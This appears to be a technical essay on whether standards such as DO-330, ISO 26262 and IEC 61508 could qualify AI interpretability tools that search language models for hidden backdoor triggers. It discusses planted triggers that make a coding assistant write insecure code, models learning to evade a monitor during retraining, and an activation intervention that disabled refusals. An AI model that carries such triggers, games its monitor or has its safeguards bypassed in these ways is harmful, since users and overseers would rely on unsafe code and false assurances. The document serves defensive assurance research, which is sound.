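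There is some reason to be more lenient with T2 tools, such as analyzers, because a compiler can ruin a correct program, whereas an analyzer's mistake is harmless unless the program already has a fault. Suppose that one module in a hundred contains an unguarded division and the analyzer misses one in ten of these faults. One module in a thousand then goes into the product with the fault. A code generator that put such a fault into one module in ten would do a hundred times as much damage. The difference is this large only because the faults are rare. If half of the modules had one, the analyzer would let through a fault in one module in twenty, which is half as many as the generator inserts.

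EL-Sayed criticizes the 2010 edition for two deficiencies. One is that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase in proportion to the safety integrity level (SIL). The clause requires no more evidence about an analyzer for a SIL 4 system than for a SIL 1 system. Some other recommendations do vary with the SIL. For example, the edition highly recommends a safer subset of the programming language only at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

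EL-Sayed also complains that the standard requires no risk analysis of tools. This is fair for T1 tools but too sweeping for T2 and T3, because the standard requires an assessment of the reliance placed on those tools and how they might fail. EL-Sayed's example is a requirements management tool, which is in T1 and so needs neither a risk analysis nor any measures against its errors. If such a tool lost a requirement to close a valve when the pressure rises, the programmers might never write that function and the testers might never check for it. Wildmoser and colleagues explain that under ISO 26262, requirements management tools have to go through the evaluation like any other tool.

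### The draft third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 would replace this scheme with one closer to that of ISO 26262. EL-Sayed presented draft tables for it in November 2024. The tables combine the tool's impact, the team's ability to detect the tool's errors and the effect on safety into a required level from 1 to 4, which the draft calls the tool usage level for safety (TUS).

The draft keeps the distinction between tools that can insert errors and tools that can miss them. Tool impact class 3 (TIC3) covers tools that automatically generate or transform software and could introduce an error into a safety function. TIC2 covers tools that are meant to detect errors and could fail to do so. TIC1 covers tools whose errors have a negligible effect compared with human errors, and these tools need no qualification.

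The draft also has three detection ratings with the same names as those in ISO 26262, but it defines them by where the team detects the tool's errors. TD1 applies if the team finds them in the tool's direct input or output, TD2 if it finds them in data derived from that input or output, and TD3 if it finds them in neither.

The analyzer's direct input is the source code, so a reviewer who still searches the code for unguarded divisions would justify TD1. Robustness tests examine the compiled program, which the compiler derives from the source, so they would justify TD2. This rule is easier to apply than a judgment about high or medium confidence, but it can give too much credit to a careless reviewer and too little to an excellent set of tests.

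The table below gives the minimum usage level in EL-Sayed's version of the draft. The draft grades safety impact from 1 to 4, apparently to match SIL 1 to SIL 4. A dash means the draft sets no minimum.

| Tool impact class | Safety impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC2: could miss errors | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| TIC3: could insert errors | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
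| | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A tool that could insert errors never needs more than one level above a tool that could only miss them, and in eight of the twelve combinations both need the same level. The gap is much wider in DO-178C, where a code generator for Level A software needs TQL-1 and an analyzer needs TQL-4 at most. The draft also fixes the problem EL-Sayed identified with SIL. If nothing else checks its results, an analyzer needs level 1 for the least critical systems and level 3 for the most critical.

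The usage level determines what evidence the draft calls for. At level 1, the draft highly recommends a plan for using the tool, its classification and its user documentation. At level 2, it also highly recommends an assessment of the tool in its working environment, configuration management, a record of successful use and a process for dealing with known problems. At level 3, it also highly recommends evidence that the developer specified and verified the tool. It highly recommends evidence about the tool's architecture and the testing of its individual modules only at level 4.

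This would considerably change the requirements for an analyzer used in a SIL 4 system when no other checks back it up. Under the 2010 edition, the team needs no evidence that the analyzer conforms to its documentation. At level 3, the team would be expected to show how the developer specified the tool and verified it against that specification. But a team could reduce the requirement to level 1 by having people continue to search the source code for the faults the analyzer is meant to find.

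The draft that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote in February 2025 still uses the scheme. Its Annex H has tables for the detection ratings, the rules that balance impact against detection, and the evidence required at each usage level. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard has to follow it. EL-Sayed's tables are older than this draft, and IEC may have changed individual entries since.

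IEC registered the final draft on June 1, 2026, according to its project listing. Voting closed on November 13, 2026, according to a later catalog entry (IEC, 2026), which still lists the edition as in development and gives no result. The main changes listed there include new requirements for off-line support tools in Annex H, so the annex remained in the final draft. IEC has also added a reference to these tools in Part 2, which covers the whole safety-related system, including its hardware.

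The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a web page from a British industry group, predicts that the third edition will be available in early 2027. The page may be out of date, since it also lists the February 2025 draft as due in early 2026. The 2010 edition remains current until IEC publishes the new one.

The February 2025 draft contains no detailed requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) and, according to its foreword, only refers to outside guidance. Annex H could still apply to an AI tool that a team uses during development, but the team would have only its general rules on planning, documentation and verification to follow.

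### One analyzer under three standards

The table below shows how each standard treats the division-by-zero analyzer as the team gives up its other checks for unguarded divisions.

| Other checks for the same faults | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508, 2010 edition | IEC 61508, draft third edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code review and tests | No qualification | TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | T2 | No minimum at SIL 1 and 2; level 1 at SIL 3 and 4 |
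| Tests only | Criterion 3: TQL-5 for Levels A to D | TD2, so TCL2 | T2 | Level 1 at SIL 1 and 2; level 2 at SIL 3 and 4 |
| None | Criterion 2: TQL-4 for Levels A and B, TQL-5 for C and D | TD3, so TCL3 | T2 | Level 1 at SIL 1 and 2; level 2 at SIL 3; level 3 at SIL 4 |

The ISO 26262 column involves some judgment. A team with unusually thorough tests might argue for TD1 in the middle row and avoid qualification. Under DO-178C, the same team would have to qualify the tool if it wanted credit for replacing the code review. In the top row, TD1 might not be justified if the reviewers were tired or rushed.

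In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the analyzer stays in T2 whatever the team does with its other checks. In the other columns, the team needs more evidence as it drops other ways to find the fault, although in DO-178C this affects the level only for the most critical software. If the team keeps testing, DO-178C requires the same level for all software, whereas the requirement in the draft third edition still rises with the SIL.

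DO-178C and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 treat missing an error as much less serious than inserting one. ISO 26262 makes no such distinction, so an analyzer and a code generator are both at TCL3 if nothing else would catch their errors. This makes sense for the driver, because an unguarded division in the brake software is equally dangerous whether a tool inserted it or failed to report it. Treating missed errors more leniently is reasonable when faults are rare, but a team needs some idea of how rare they are before it can rely on that reasoning, and nobody has a dependable estimate of how often AI models have hidden goals.

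An AI interpreter that only investigates and reports would be classified like the analyzer. If its report of finding nothing were the only evidence that a model had no hidden goal, it would be at TCL3 by the reasoning of ISO 26262, and the developer would have to qualify it. By the reasoning of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the interpreter would be a T2 tool. The developer would have to document what it does and assess how much they rely on it, but would not have to show that it can find a hidden goal.

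## The case for qualifying an AI interpreter as a verification tool

A developer who wants to rely on an interpreter's null report could do what the avionics team does with its code checker and show that the tool finds a stated kind of fault at least as well as the people it replaces. Nobody seems to have argued in print for qualifying an AI interpreter under DO-330, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, so anyone making the argument has to build it from the text of the standards, with some help from proposals for validating other AI evaluators.

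Existing standards leave room to qualify an AI interpreter as a verification tool. Aviation standards require only that a tool be as dependable as the process it replaces. People who search a neural network by hand miss faults, so an interpreter that misses some could still qualify. TQL-5 relies on tests in the environment where the tool will be used and requires no data on how the vendor built it. This helps with an interpreter because nobody can fully explain how the language model inside it works.

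Fields outside aviation can also adopt DO-330. According to Pothon, this is partly why the committee published it separately instead of as a supplement to DO-178C. Each field has to define its own qualification criteria and the TQLs that go with them, and an appendix reproduces the rules for air traffic management software as a model. LDRA's *Clarifying and fulfilling test tool qualification requirements* recommends borrowing the method from DO-330 or ISO 26262 wherever another standard requires a team to assess its tools but doesn't explain how. LDRA sells testing tools and the evidence packs for them, so it has an interest in teams following this advice. Still, some standards do leave out this explanation, and an AI developer who wants to assess an interpreter has even less guidance.

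### One interpreter in four uses

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and trains a new version every month from the same base model. The company worries that someone could tamper with the training data to plant a trigger, a phrase that makes the assistant write insecure code whenever a prompt contains it. Before each release, analysts search the model's internal features for signs of a trigger, and testers run thousands of prompts to try to set one off. The company then acquires an interpreter that can search the features much faster than the analysts.

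The company might begin by using the interpreter only for leads. The interpreter lists suspicious features, and the analysts look at those first but still read the rest. If the interpreter misses a trigger, the analysts are as likely to find it as they were before. The company claims no credit for the tool, so DO-178C requires no qualification. Under ISO 26262, a careful second search by the analysts would justify TD1, which would put the interpreter at TCL1. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, it is a T2 tool.

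This holds only as long as the analysts read the rest, because checking the leads exposes false alarms but not missed triggers. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes rules for using AI in safety-critical engineering and warns that AI advice can make human decisions worse. Research that Tan cites found that both novices and experts become complacent about automation, and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. If the analysts start to skip features that the interpreter didn't list, the company is relying on an unqualified tool without having decided to.

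The company could instead let the interpreter replace the analysts' reading while the testers carry on. This falls under criterion 3, so the interpreter needs TQL-5. Under ISO 26262, the rating depends on how likely the testers are to find a trigger that the interpreter missed. A test prompt sets off a trigger only if it happens to include the right phrase, so TD3 may be more accurate than TD2, which would put the interpreter at TCL3.

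If the interpreter reports nothing month after month, the company may want to drop the prompt tests as well. It would then be using the interpreter's examination of the model's features to claim credit for checking the model's behavior, which the testers used to do. Criterion 2 would apply, as it did to the analyzer that replaced robustness tests. For software at Level A or B, that criterion requires TQL-4, which calls for a description of every function in the tool. Such a description may be impossible to write for a language model. The company could avoid the problem by keeping the tests.

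A developer could also feed the interpreter's findings back into training. If the interpreter identifies a feature as part of a trigger, an automatic process might retrain the assistant to suppress it. If the feature actually helped the assistant recognize unsafe input, the retraining introduces a fault. Because the interpreter can now insert errors, it meets criterion 1 and needs qualification at a level ranging from TQL-4 for Level D software to TQL-1 for Level A. It also becomes a T3 tool under IEC 61508, because the model's weights determine what the product does, even though they aren't executable code in the usual sense.

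A code checker's findings also lead to changes, but the checker doesn't meet criterion 1 because a programmer writes each correction and the project verifies the result. The company could likewise keep its interpreter out of criterion 1 by having engineers decide on each change and then examine the retrained model in full. The danger is greatest when the findings go directly into training without anyone reviewing them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) discusses medical systems that use one language model's scores to train another. It warns that the training reinforces any error the two models share, and that the trained model can learn to raise its score without getting better. A coding assistant trained on an interpreter's findings might similarly learn to avoid being flagged without having fewer faults, which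 would make the interpreter's next null report weaker evidence than its last.

| Use of the interpreter | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508, 2010 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests leads, while people still search everything | No qualification | TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | T2 |
| Replaces human reading of the model's components, while tests continue | Criterion 3: TQL-5 | TD2 or TD3, so TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 |
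| Its null report justifies dropping the tests | Criterion 2: TQL-4 for Levels A and B, TQL-5 for C and D | TD3, so TCL3 | T2 |
| Its findings go straight into retraining | Criterion 1: TQL-1 to TQL-4 | TCL3 unless something else would catch the errors | T3 |

Pothon describes a gradual way to move from criterion 3 to criterion 2. The team first qualifies the tool at TQL-5, keeps its other checks, and records what happens in service. If some of those checks never find an error, the team can propose dropping them and use the record as part of its evidence for TQL-4. For the coding assistant, though, two years of tests that found no triggers could mean that the interpreter caught them all, that there were none, or that the tests couldn't find the ones the interpreter missed. The record would be more useful if the company secretly planted triggers in some of the versions it sent for examination.

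### Operational requirements for a narrow use

The most promising of these uses for a first attempt at qualification is replacing the analysts' reading, since TQL-5 is enough and the prompt tests continue. LDRA explains that operational requirements must be verifiable, and detailed enough to show that the tool's output corresponds to the activity it replaces. "Finds hidden goals" would fail on both counts. A short set for the coding assistant might look like this, with figures that are only examples:

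| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Target family | The interpreter accepts only versions of the assistant trained from one named base model. | Submit a model trained from a different base and confirm that the interpreter declines it. |
| Class of fault | It looks for a fixed phrase of up to ten words that makes the assistant write code with any of five listed security flaws. | Ask the analysts to compare this definition with everything they used to look for. Plant triggers of different lengths for each of the five flaws. |
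| Instruments | It may prompt the target, patch its activations and use one named sparse autoencoder. It may not change the target's weights. | Inspect the log of instrument calls, and compare the weights before and after each run. |
| Detection rate | When it gives a verdict on a target with a trigger, it reports the trigger at least 90% of the time, and at least as often as the analysts would. | Give the interpreter and the analysts the same set of targets, some with planted triggers, without revealing which. |
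| False alarms | It reports a trigger in no more than 5% of targets that have none. | Run it on clean targets, including some with features that look suspicious. |
| Cannot tell | It reports that it cannot tell if an experiment fails or stops early, if time runs out, or if the autoencoder represents the target's activity too poorly. It gives a verdict on at least 80% of targets. | Interrupt experiments, shorten the time limit and supply a damaged autoencoder. Then count the verdicts on ordinary targets. |

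The comparison with the analysts' old job serves the same purpose as the review that would have caught the missing macros. The analysts may have looked for triggers that depend on a date or a topic, which the definition in the table leaves out. If so, the company would have to widen the definition and plant those kinds of triggers too, or keep people looking for them.

Aviation standards don't require a detection rate at TQL-5, but a language model can agree closely with human experts and still miss most faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared language models with human judges at finding faulty pairs in BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. A panel of three model verdicts agreed with the human majority on 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But it found only 11% of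 the faulty pairs, while the five people found 44%. Most pairs were sound, so a panel could agree with people on nearly all of them by approving almost everything. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor AI systems for compliance with regulations, points out that a judge that passes every response is perfectly reliable but has no validity.

To support a 90% detection rate, the interpreter would have to find the trigger in all 29 of 29 targets, because a tool that missed one in ten would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Demonstrating a 99% rate the same way takes 299 targets, a figure Tan gives for a similar problem. Tan restricts such a guarantee to one fixed version of the AI system and one recurring population of cases. The monthly releases are such a population if the planted triggers resemble real ones. A laboratory examining a single new model, unlike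 any it has built before, has no comparable population to sample from.

The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want auditors to report both or neither, because a tool can detect every fault by flagging everything. The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean targets are tested. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested language models as auditors of work done by chains of AI agents. When the work was sound and no agent had raised an alarm, the auditor reported no defects in nearly 8,000 cases. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor claimed a defect in 35% of sound cases with one chain and 75% with another. A company that tested its interpreter only on models with nothing odd about them might therefore measure a false-alarm rate close to zero, then find a much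 higher rate in use.

The same experiments show why the company should test the interpreter with the exact instructions it will use in service. In an earlier run, the instructions said that somebody had introduced a defect, and the auditor accepted this in 62% and 83% of the sound cases in which no agent had raised an alarm. *Audit Without Verification* treats those figures only as a measure of obedience. For an interpreter at TQL-5, the instructions would be part of the tool, and the company would keep them under configuration control.

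Once a company knows both error rates, it can sometimes correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses them to certify a language model with an imperfect judge while limiting the risk of passing an unreliable model. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad responses, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 12% of all responses. The true share of bad responses must then be about 8%, because 90% of 8% plus 5% of 92% is roughly 12%. The correction needs many responses from the model. It can't turn a null report on one model into proof that the model has no trigger, but it shows that certification can rest on an evaluator known to be fallible.

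The last requirement in the table covers unfinished searches, because a report on half a search could easily be mistaken for a report on a complete search that found nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an automated survey of 3,413 public web addresses that excluded 82 because the program might have read only part of the page. Each record could be authentic and still describe only the beginning of a page. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. An interpreter that reported "cannot tell" whenever the work got difficult would be safe but useless, so the table also sets a minimum share of cases in which it must reach a verdict. Tan pairs a limit on errors with a minimum acceptance rate for the same reason.

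### Proposals to validate AI evaluators

The closest published proposal is MedJUDGE, a framework for using language models to judge the output of medical AI. Li and colleagues proposed it in a review of 49 studies that used such judges. In 13 of the studies, no human experts validated the judge, and 36 did not test it for bias. MedJUDGE sorts the uses of a judge into three tiers. Tier A covers research with no direct effect on patients, Tier B covers output that a person verifies before clinical use, and Tier C covers output that may directly influence care, such as medication alerts.

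The evidence required rises with the tier, much as it does in the safety standards. At Tier C, users should test the judge on a panel of models from several families, validate it with specialists from several institutions, and get an outside audit of the bias tests. They should also lock the model version and rerun all the validation tests before accepting an update. Unlike DO-330, MedJUDGE also limits the probability of error for the whole evaluation system, to 30% at Tier A, 10% at Tier B and 5% at Tier C. Li and colleagues describe these limits as starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks. Only one of the 49 studies involved a judge in routine use.

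Tan's proposal for engineering, like DO-178C, ties assurance to a particular use. The same AI system may give advice in one part of a project, write drafts for an engineer to approve in another, and have no role in a third. In one arrangement Tan describes, the AI's output goes forward without individual review if a calibrated test accepts it. This is close to what the company would do with its interpreter. Tan tried the framework on 17 units of work in the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, but none of them used this arrangement.

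Ghanem and Al-Bander are more concerned with who runs the auditor. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many components it shares with the system under audit, and who could have tampered with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An interpreter run by a second team inside the company would get a 1 for control, however good it was. Under their provisional minimums, it could support only a low-risk use. They also require a named person, never an AI system, to issue the opinion. Their grades measure independence, so an auditor with top marks could still be bad at finding triggers, and the company would also need to measure the auditor's detection rate.

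Other researchers would not rely on a language model for certification. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to use language-model judges mainly for screening and not as the final certifier in high-stakes decisions. Under that advice, the company could use its interpreter to find leads, but would still have to run its tests when the interpreter found nothing. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. The models found some real problems, but they also made things up or gave comments too general to help, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and a qualification test would show whether a newer model does well enough at a particular task.

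### Interpretability in safety cases

AI developers have already considered using evidence from inside a model to argue that it is safe. Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for future models at ASL-4, a capability level in its safety policy, and one relied on interpretability. Anthropic stressed that the sketches were hypothetical. The forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* notes that Roger Grosse, who wrote them, conceded that none "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses an exhaustive search for misalignment as the last step before deployment, but judges interpretability "very far" from giving the confidence a safety case would need.

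Supporters of qualification could reply that nobody can tell how far to trust an interpreter without deciding how much confidence the safety case needs, and in what. A company can test this year whether an interpreter detects 90% of one kind of trigger in one family of models, but that result would be a small part of a full safety case. Anthropic has released a report on misalignment risks from its existing models, as a trial of what it calls an affirmative case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages covering nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. An interpreter qualified to find trigger phrases might help with one or two of those pathways.

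Some safety engineers would welcome more borrowing from their field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training center for safe AI, argues that the safety cases sketched so far by AI alignment researchers have significant limitations, and offers lessons from established assurance methods. Tool qualification would be a natural addition to those lessons, because a safety case depends on the soundness of the tools that produced its evidence.

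### Choosing criticality levels

DO-178C's table can't give a TQL until somebody has assigned the software a level from A to D, and AI development has no agreed equivalent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve policies, each belonging to a single company. A company can also change its levels. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules as its models approached the level it calls "Critical" for hacking ability.

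The law provides some common categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks defined in California's law on frontier AI and the systemic risks in the European Union's AI Act. But a single category for the gravest risks doesn't provide a scale for separating a trigger that could bring down one customer's website from one that could open a power company's network to attackers.

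The company could use the interpreter in place of the analysts' reading without a full scale, because criterion 3 leads to TQL-5 at every level. It would only have to agree that a trigger in the released assistant would do some harm. It would need a full scale before it dropped the tests or sent findings straight into retraining, because the required TQL for those uses depends on the level.

A scale would have to measure the harm an undetected fault could do in a particular deployment, rather than the model's capability. A strong model on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than a weaker one that writes code for hospitals. MedJUDGE shows that a field can define levels this way, since the same judge could be in Tier A when it grades research answers and Tier C when it checks medication alerts.

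Somebody would also have to choose the TQL for each combination of level and criterion, and DO-178C's table is an obvious starting point. They would then have to choose the detection rate that each level requires, and aviation has no figures to copy for that. MedJUDGE's limits show how rough the first choices might be. Li and colleagues based the 30% limit on the finding that physicians disagree with one another about 27% of the time, then set stricter limits for the higher tiers by judgment.

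The hardest choice may be who accepts the result. In aviation, the authority's engineers check the qualification level a team proposes. Unless a regulator or another outside body does this for AI, the company with the coding assistant will set its own level, choose its own detection rate and decide whether its interpreter has passed.

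## The case for checking the interpreter's output instead of qualifying it

The company could avoid most of these decisions by leaving the interpreter unqualified and checking its output. It would claim no credit for the tool, so it would not have to choose a qualification level or measure a detection rate. Aviation teams already check their compilers' output instead of qualifying the compilers.

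*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on language models in systems engineering, argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the output within an approved process. The paper proposes using a language model to help engineers write and search the shared record of a design, with a named person accountable for every statement that enters the record. Applying this proposal to interpreters extends it beyond writing and search assistants.

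Checking the output is easier when the assistant writes than when it searches. An engineer can read a drafted requirement and see whether it is wrong. But suppose the engineer asks which requirements depend on a relief valve, and the assistant lists four of the five. All four are correct, so even a careful reading of the answer will not reveal the missing one. If the assistant reports that it found none, the engineer likewise cannot tell from the answer whether it missed any.

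### Using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one

A team can qualify a second tool to verify the first tool's output, so people don't have to do all the checking themselves. DO-330 discusses this arrangement in FAQ D.7. Pothon lists four concerns that the FAQ addresses: whether the checking tool covers every objective for the output, the conditions it operates in, errors that could affect both tools, and interference by the unqualified tool.

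Checking the output instead of qualifying the tool could suit code written by a language model. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for C++ programs to compute checksums, which show whether data changed in transmission. The request specified full compliance with MISRA C++, a coding standard for critical systems. Umer checked the results with PC-lint Plus, a static analyzer. The programs were only 52 to 69 lines long, yet each had 13 to 67 violations. Umer concluded that nobody should rely on such code in a safety-critical application without a thorough manual review or static analysis. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better, but a team that checks every program with a dependable analyzer doesn't need to know how good the chatbot is.

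According to Pothon, the main concern was whether the qualified tool could satisfy all the objectives that apply to the unqualified tool's output. In Umer's test, DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. A qualified analyzer could earn credit for the coding rules, but the team would still need other evidence that the program worked correctly.

The checking tool also has to run with the right configuration. Umer loaded a settings file for the 2008 edition of MISRA C++. With the wrong file, the tool might have applied fewer rules, and the shorter list of violations would have made the code look better than it was.

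The check could be worthless if the same cause makes both tools fail. Pothon suggests using separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches, and the FAQ also deals with components that both tools use, such as libraries. If the company checked its interpreter with a second one built on the same language model, both might dismiss the same suspicious feature through the same faulty reasoning.

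Finally, the unqualified tool must not interfere with the checking tool. DO-330 calls this "protection", and teams can achieve it by separating the tools in memory and running time or by deactivating some functions. If an objective requires independent verification, the separation must be stricter.

A checking program needs more protection from an agent that can run its own code than from a compiler. InterpAgent, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system for finding and explaining features, has two sub-agents that work in one shared Python environment with persistent memory. This is convenient for research, but if the company put its checking program in the same environment, the interpreter could overwrite the program's settings or results, even by accident. The company would do better to run the checks on a separate machine, using a copy of the findings that the interpreter can't change.

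### How a solver proves that it found nothing

PC-lint Plus can check a chatbot's program because the whole program is available to read. A tool that searches for faults and finds none may leave nothing comparable to check. Model checkers, which look for ways a system could violate a stated property, have long had this problem.

Kind 2 is an open-source model checker. If it finds a violation, it prints a counterexample that gives the value of every variable at each step until the property fails. Engineers can usually run the system with those values and watch it fail. But most model checkers can't supply any evidence for their result when they find no violation. *Proof Certificates*, a page in Kind 2's documentation, calls this unsatisfactory because model checkers are complex and can themselves contain errors.

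Kind 2 therefore produces a proof when it claims that a property holds. Its documentation uses the example of a toy system with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one output, *c*. The output starts at 1.0, and at each later step it becomes the larger of its previous value and *a* + *b*. The property is that *c* is positive whenever *a* and *b* are both positive.

No set of tests can cover every sequence of inputs, because there are infinitely many. But a proof could use a stronger fact, that *c* is always positive. A separate program can confirm this fact and the property in three steps:

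1. *c* is positive at the start, because it is 1.0.
2. If *c* is positive at one step, it is positive at the next, because it never decreases.
3. If *c* is always positive, then it is positive whenever *a* and *b* are.

*I* stands for the starting condition, *T* for the rule that leads from one state *s* to the next state *s′*, *P* for the property and *F* for the stronger fact. In general, the program has to confirm that *I*(*s*) implies *F*(*s*), that *F*(*s*) and *T*(*s*, *s′*) together imply *F*(*s′*), and that *F*(*s*) implies *P*(*s*). For some systems, the second check has to assume that *F* held for several states in a row.

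Finding a suitable *F* may take a long and complicated search, but checking it is much simpler. If a bug in the search produces a false *F*, one of the three checks will fail. The team can therefore put its trust in the program that checks the proof.

*Issues Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, a set of slides, describes traditional qualification as infeasible for SMT solvers, the logic engines that tools like Kind 2 use. The major solvers have 100,000 to 250,000 lines of optimized code, and people still discover bugs in the mature ones. The slides recommend requiring a proof that a much simpler program can check.

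Wagner and Mebsout's *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* describes two DO-330 case studies with the model checker Kind 2. One produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. The other showed that a team could feasibly leave Kind 2 unqualified and verify its proofs with a qualified proof checker. The work came from a study that Rockwell Collins led between 2014 and 2016, and NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the qualification of Kind 2 as simulated. The work shows how a team could make the argument, but no authority granted credit for an aircraft based on it.

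The proofs have gaps too. By default, they contain steps that the proof checker accepts without checking. The user can reduce these gaps, but the proofs then become orders of magnitude larger and take longer to generate and verify. A proof also applies only to Kind 2's translation of the system into logic, which could be wrong. Kind 2 can produce a second proof that its translation behaves the same way as one from JKind, another model checker. But if both tools mistranslate the system in the same way, both proofs could be valid and the real system could still violate the property.

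### What a reviewer can check in an interpreter's report

An interpreter's positive finding is like a counterexample because a reviewer can try it on the target. A null report comes with nothing like Kind 2's proof.

| Result | Evidence supplied | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker finds a violation | Values that lead to the violation | Run the system with those values |
| Model checker finds no violation | A proof, if the tool can produce one | Run a proof checker |
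| Interpreter finds a feature | The feature, test prompts and any intervention | Repeat the tests and the intervention on the target |
| Interpreter finds nothing | A log of the search | Repeat the search, or judge whether each experiment could have revealed the fault |

InterpAgent's safety-auditing trial, for example, produced a finding that people could check. The system found a feature linked to hazardous content in a small version of Google's Gemma 2, then pushed the model's internal activity strongly in the opposite direction. The model stopped refusing one dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and followed harmless instructions as before. This suggests that the feature contributes to refusals of a particular kind, though the demonstration used very few prompts.

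A reviewer would need the target, the feature, the strength of the push and the prompts to repeat this intervention, but would not need InterpAgent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando withheld the feature's identifier and the ready-to-run recipe because they wanted to demonstrate auditing without publishing a way to bypass refusals. A company would have to give both to its reviewers.

InterpAgent also keeps the test cases, the feature's responses and the revision history for each hypothesis. Two of its seven scores compare how strongly the feature responded to prompts that should activate it and to matched prompts that should not. A short program can rerun the prompts and recalculate both. Another four are harder to verify because they depend on the judgment of a language model, which might, for instance, rate from 0 to 10 how well the hypothesis fits the examples. A reviewer who runs the same model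 again is likely to get the same mistakes.

In the main result, a revised hypothesis beat the original one-shot label for about 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though on only 60 features. Revision probably helps, but the ranking used all seven scores, so much of the ranking came from a language model's opinion. For a finding that matters to safety, a reviewer should give more weight to the measured responses and the intervention.

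InterpAgent could easily miss a hidden trigger. To search for features, it needs prompts already sorted into groups, such as Spanish and other languages. A company looking for an unknown trigger phrase can't supply a group of prompts that contain it.

Even if the interpreter examines the right feature, it may miss the trigger. Suppose a feature responds to polite requests and also to the trigger phrase. The interpreter writes 24 prompts, half polite and half blunt, finds that the feature responds only to the polite ones, and logs it as a politeness feature. Every entry in the log is correct, so a reviewer who reruns the prompts will get the same numbers. The reviewer will also miss the trigger, because none of the prompts contained the phrase.

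Checking the log is still worthwhile. A simple program could confirm that the interpreter examined every feature on an agreed list and finished each experiment. It could then repeat some of the experiments to see whether the results match, which would expose a result that the interpreter made up.

For a real proof, the company would need a fact such as *c* always being positive, which is easy to confirm and rules out every violation at once. An interpreter that runs experiments doesn't provide such a fact, so the company can only test phrases one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word phrases.

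### Industry guidance on AI-based tools

Nuclear regulators want developers to validate their tools and are cautious about relying on either qualification or output checks alone. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out this position. It is the agreed technical view of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of 11 regulators and technical support organizations from nine countries, and does not have the force of regulation. It mainly concerns software for a plant's most critical safety functions. The latest revision states that its positions still apply to AI as the industry considers using it in nuclear plants, but the chapter on tools has no separate rules for tools that use AI.

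Under that chapter, developers of the most critical software may use only validated tools. How much qualification a tool needs depends on its effect on the software and on whether other tools or processes would detect the faults it introduces. One of the four recommended ways to validate a tool is to inspect its output. The others include certification and a sufficient record of previous use.

The task force warns that checking a tool's output manually is difficult and adds uncertainty, but also that qualification may not provide enough confidence without other evidence, such as independent checks of the output. A stricter rule applies to code generators and other tools that transform one description of the software into another. Developers need a special justification to use these tools' output without further review.

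Two other points in the chapter would affect interpreters. First, a verification tool may report a single example of an error and leave out similar ones until somebody fixes it and runs the tool again. An interpreter that stopped at the first trigger would do the same, so the company should not treat one finding as a complete list. Second, regulators must have access to the manufacturer's quality assurance documents for tools used in developing the software. If the company's interpreter ran on another firm's language model, that firm would have to cooperate, whereas TQL-5 requires nothing from the tool's developer.

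ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI systems in vehicles, but its scope states that it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. According to UL Solutions, it does address how to demonstrate confidence in the tools developers use to build AI models.

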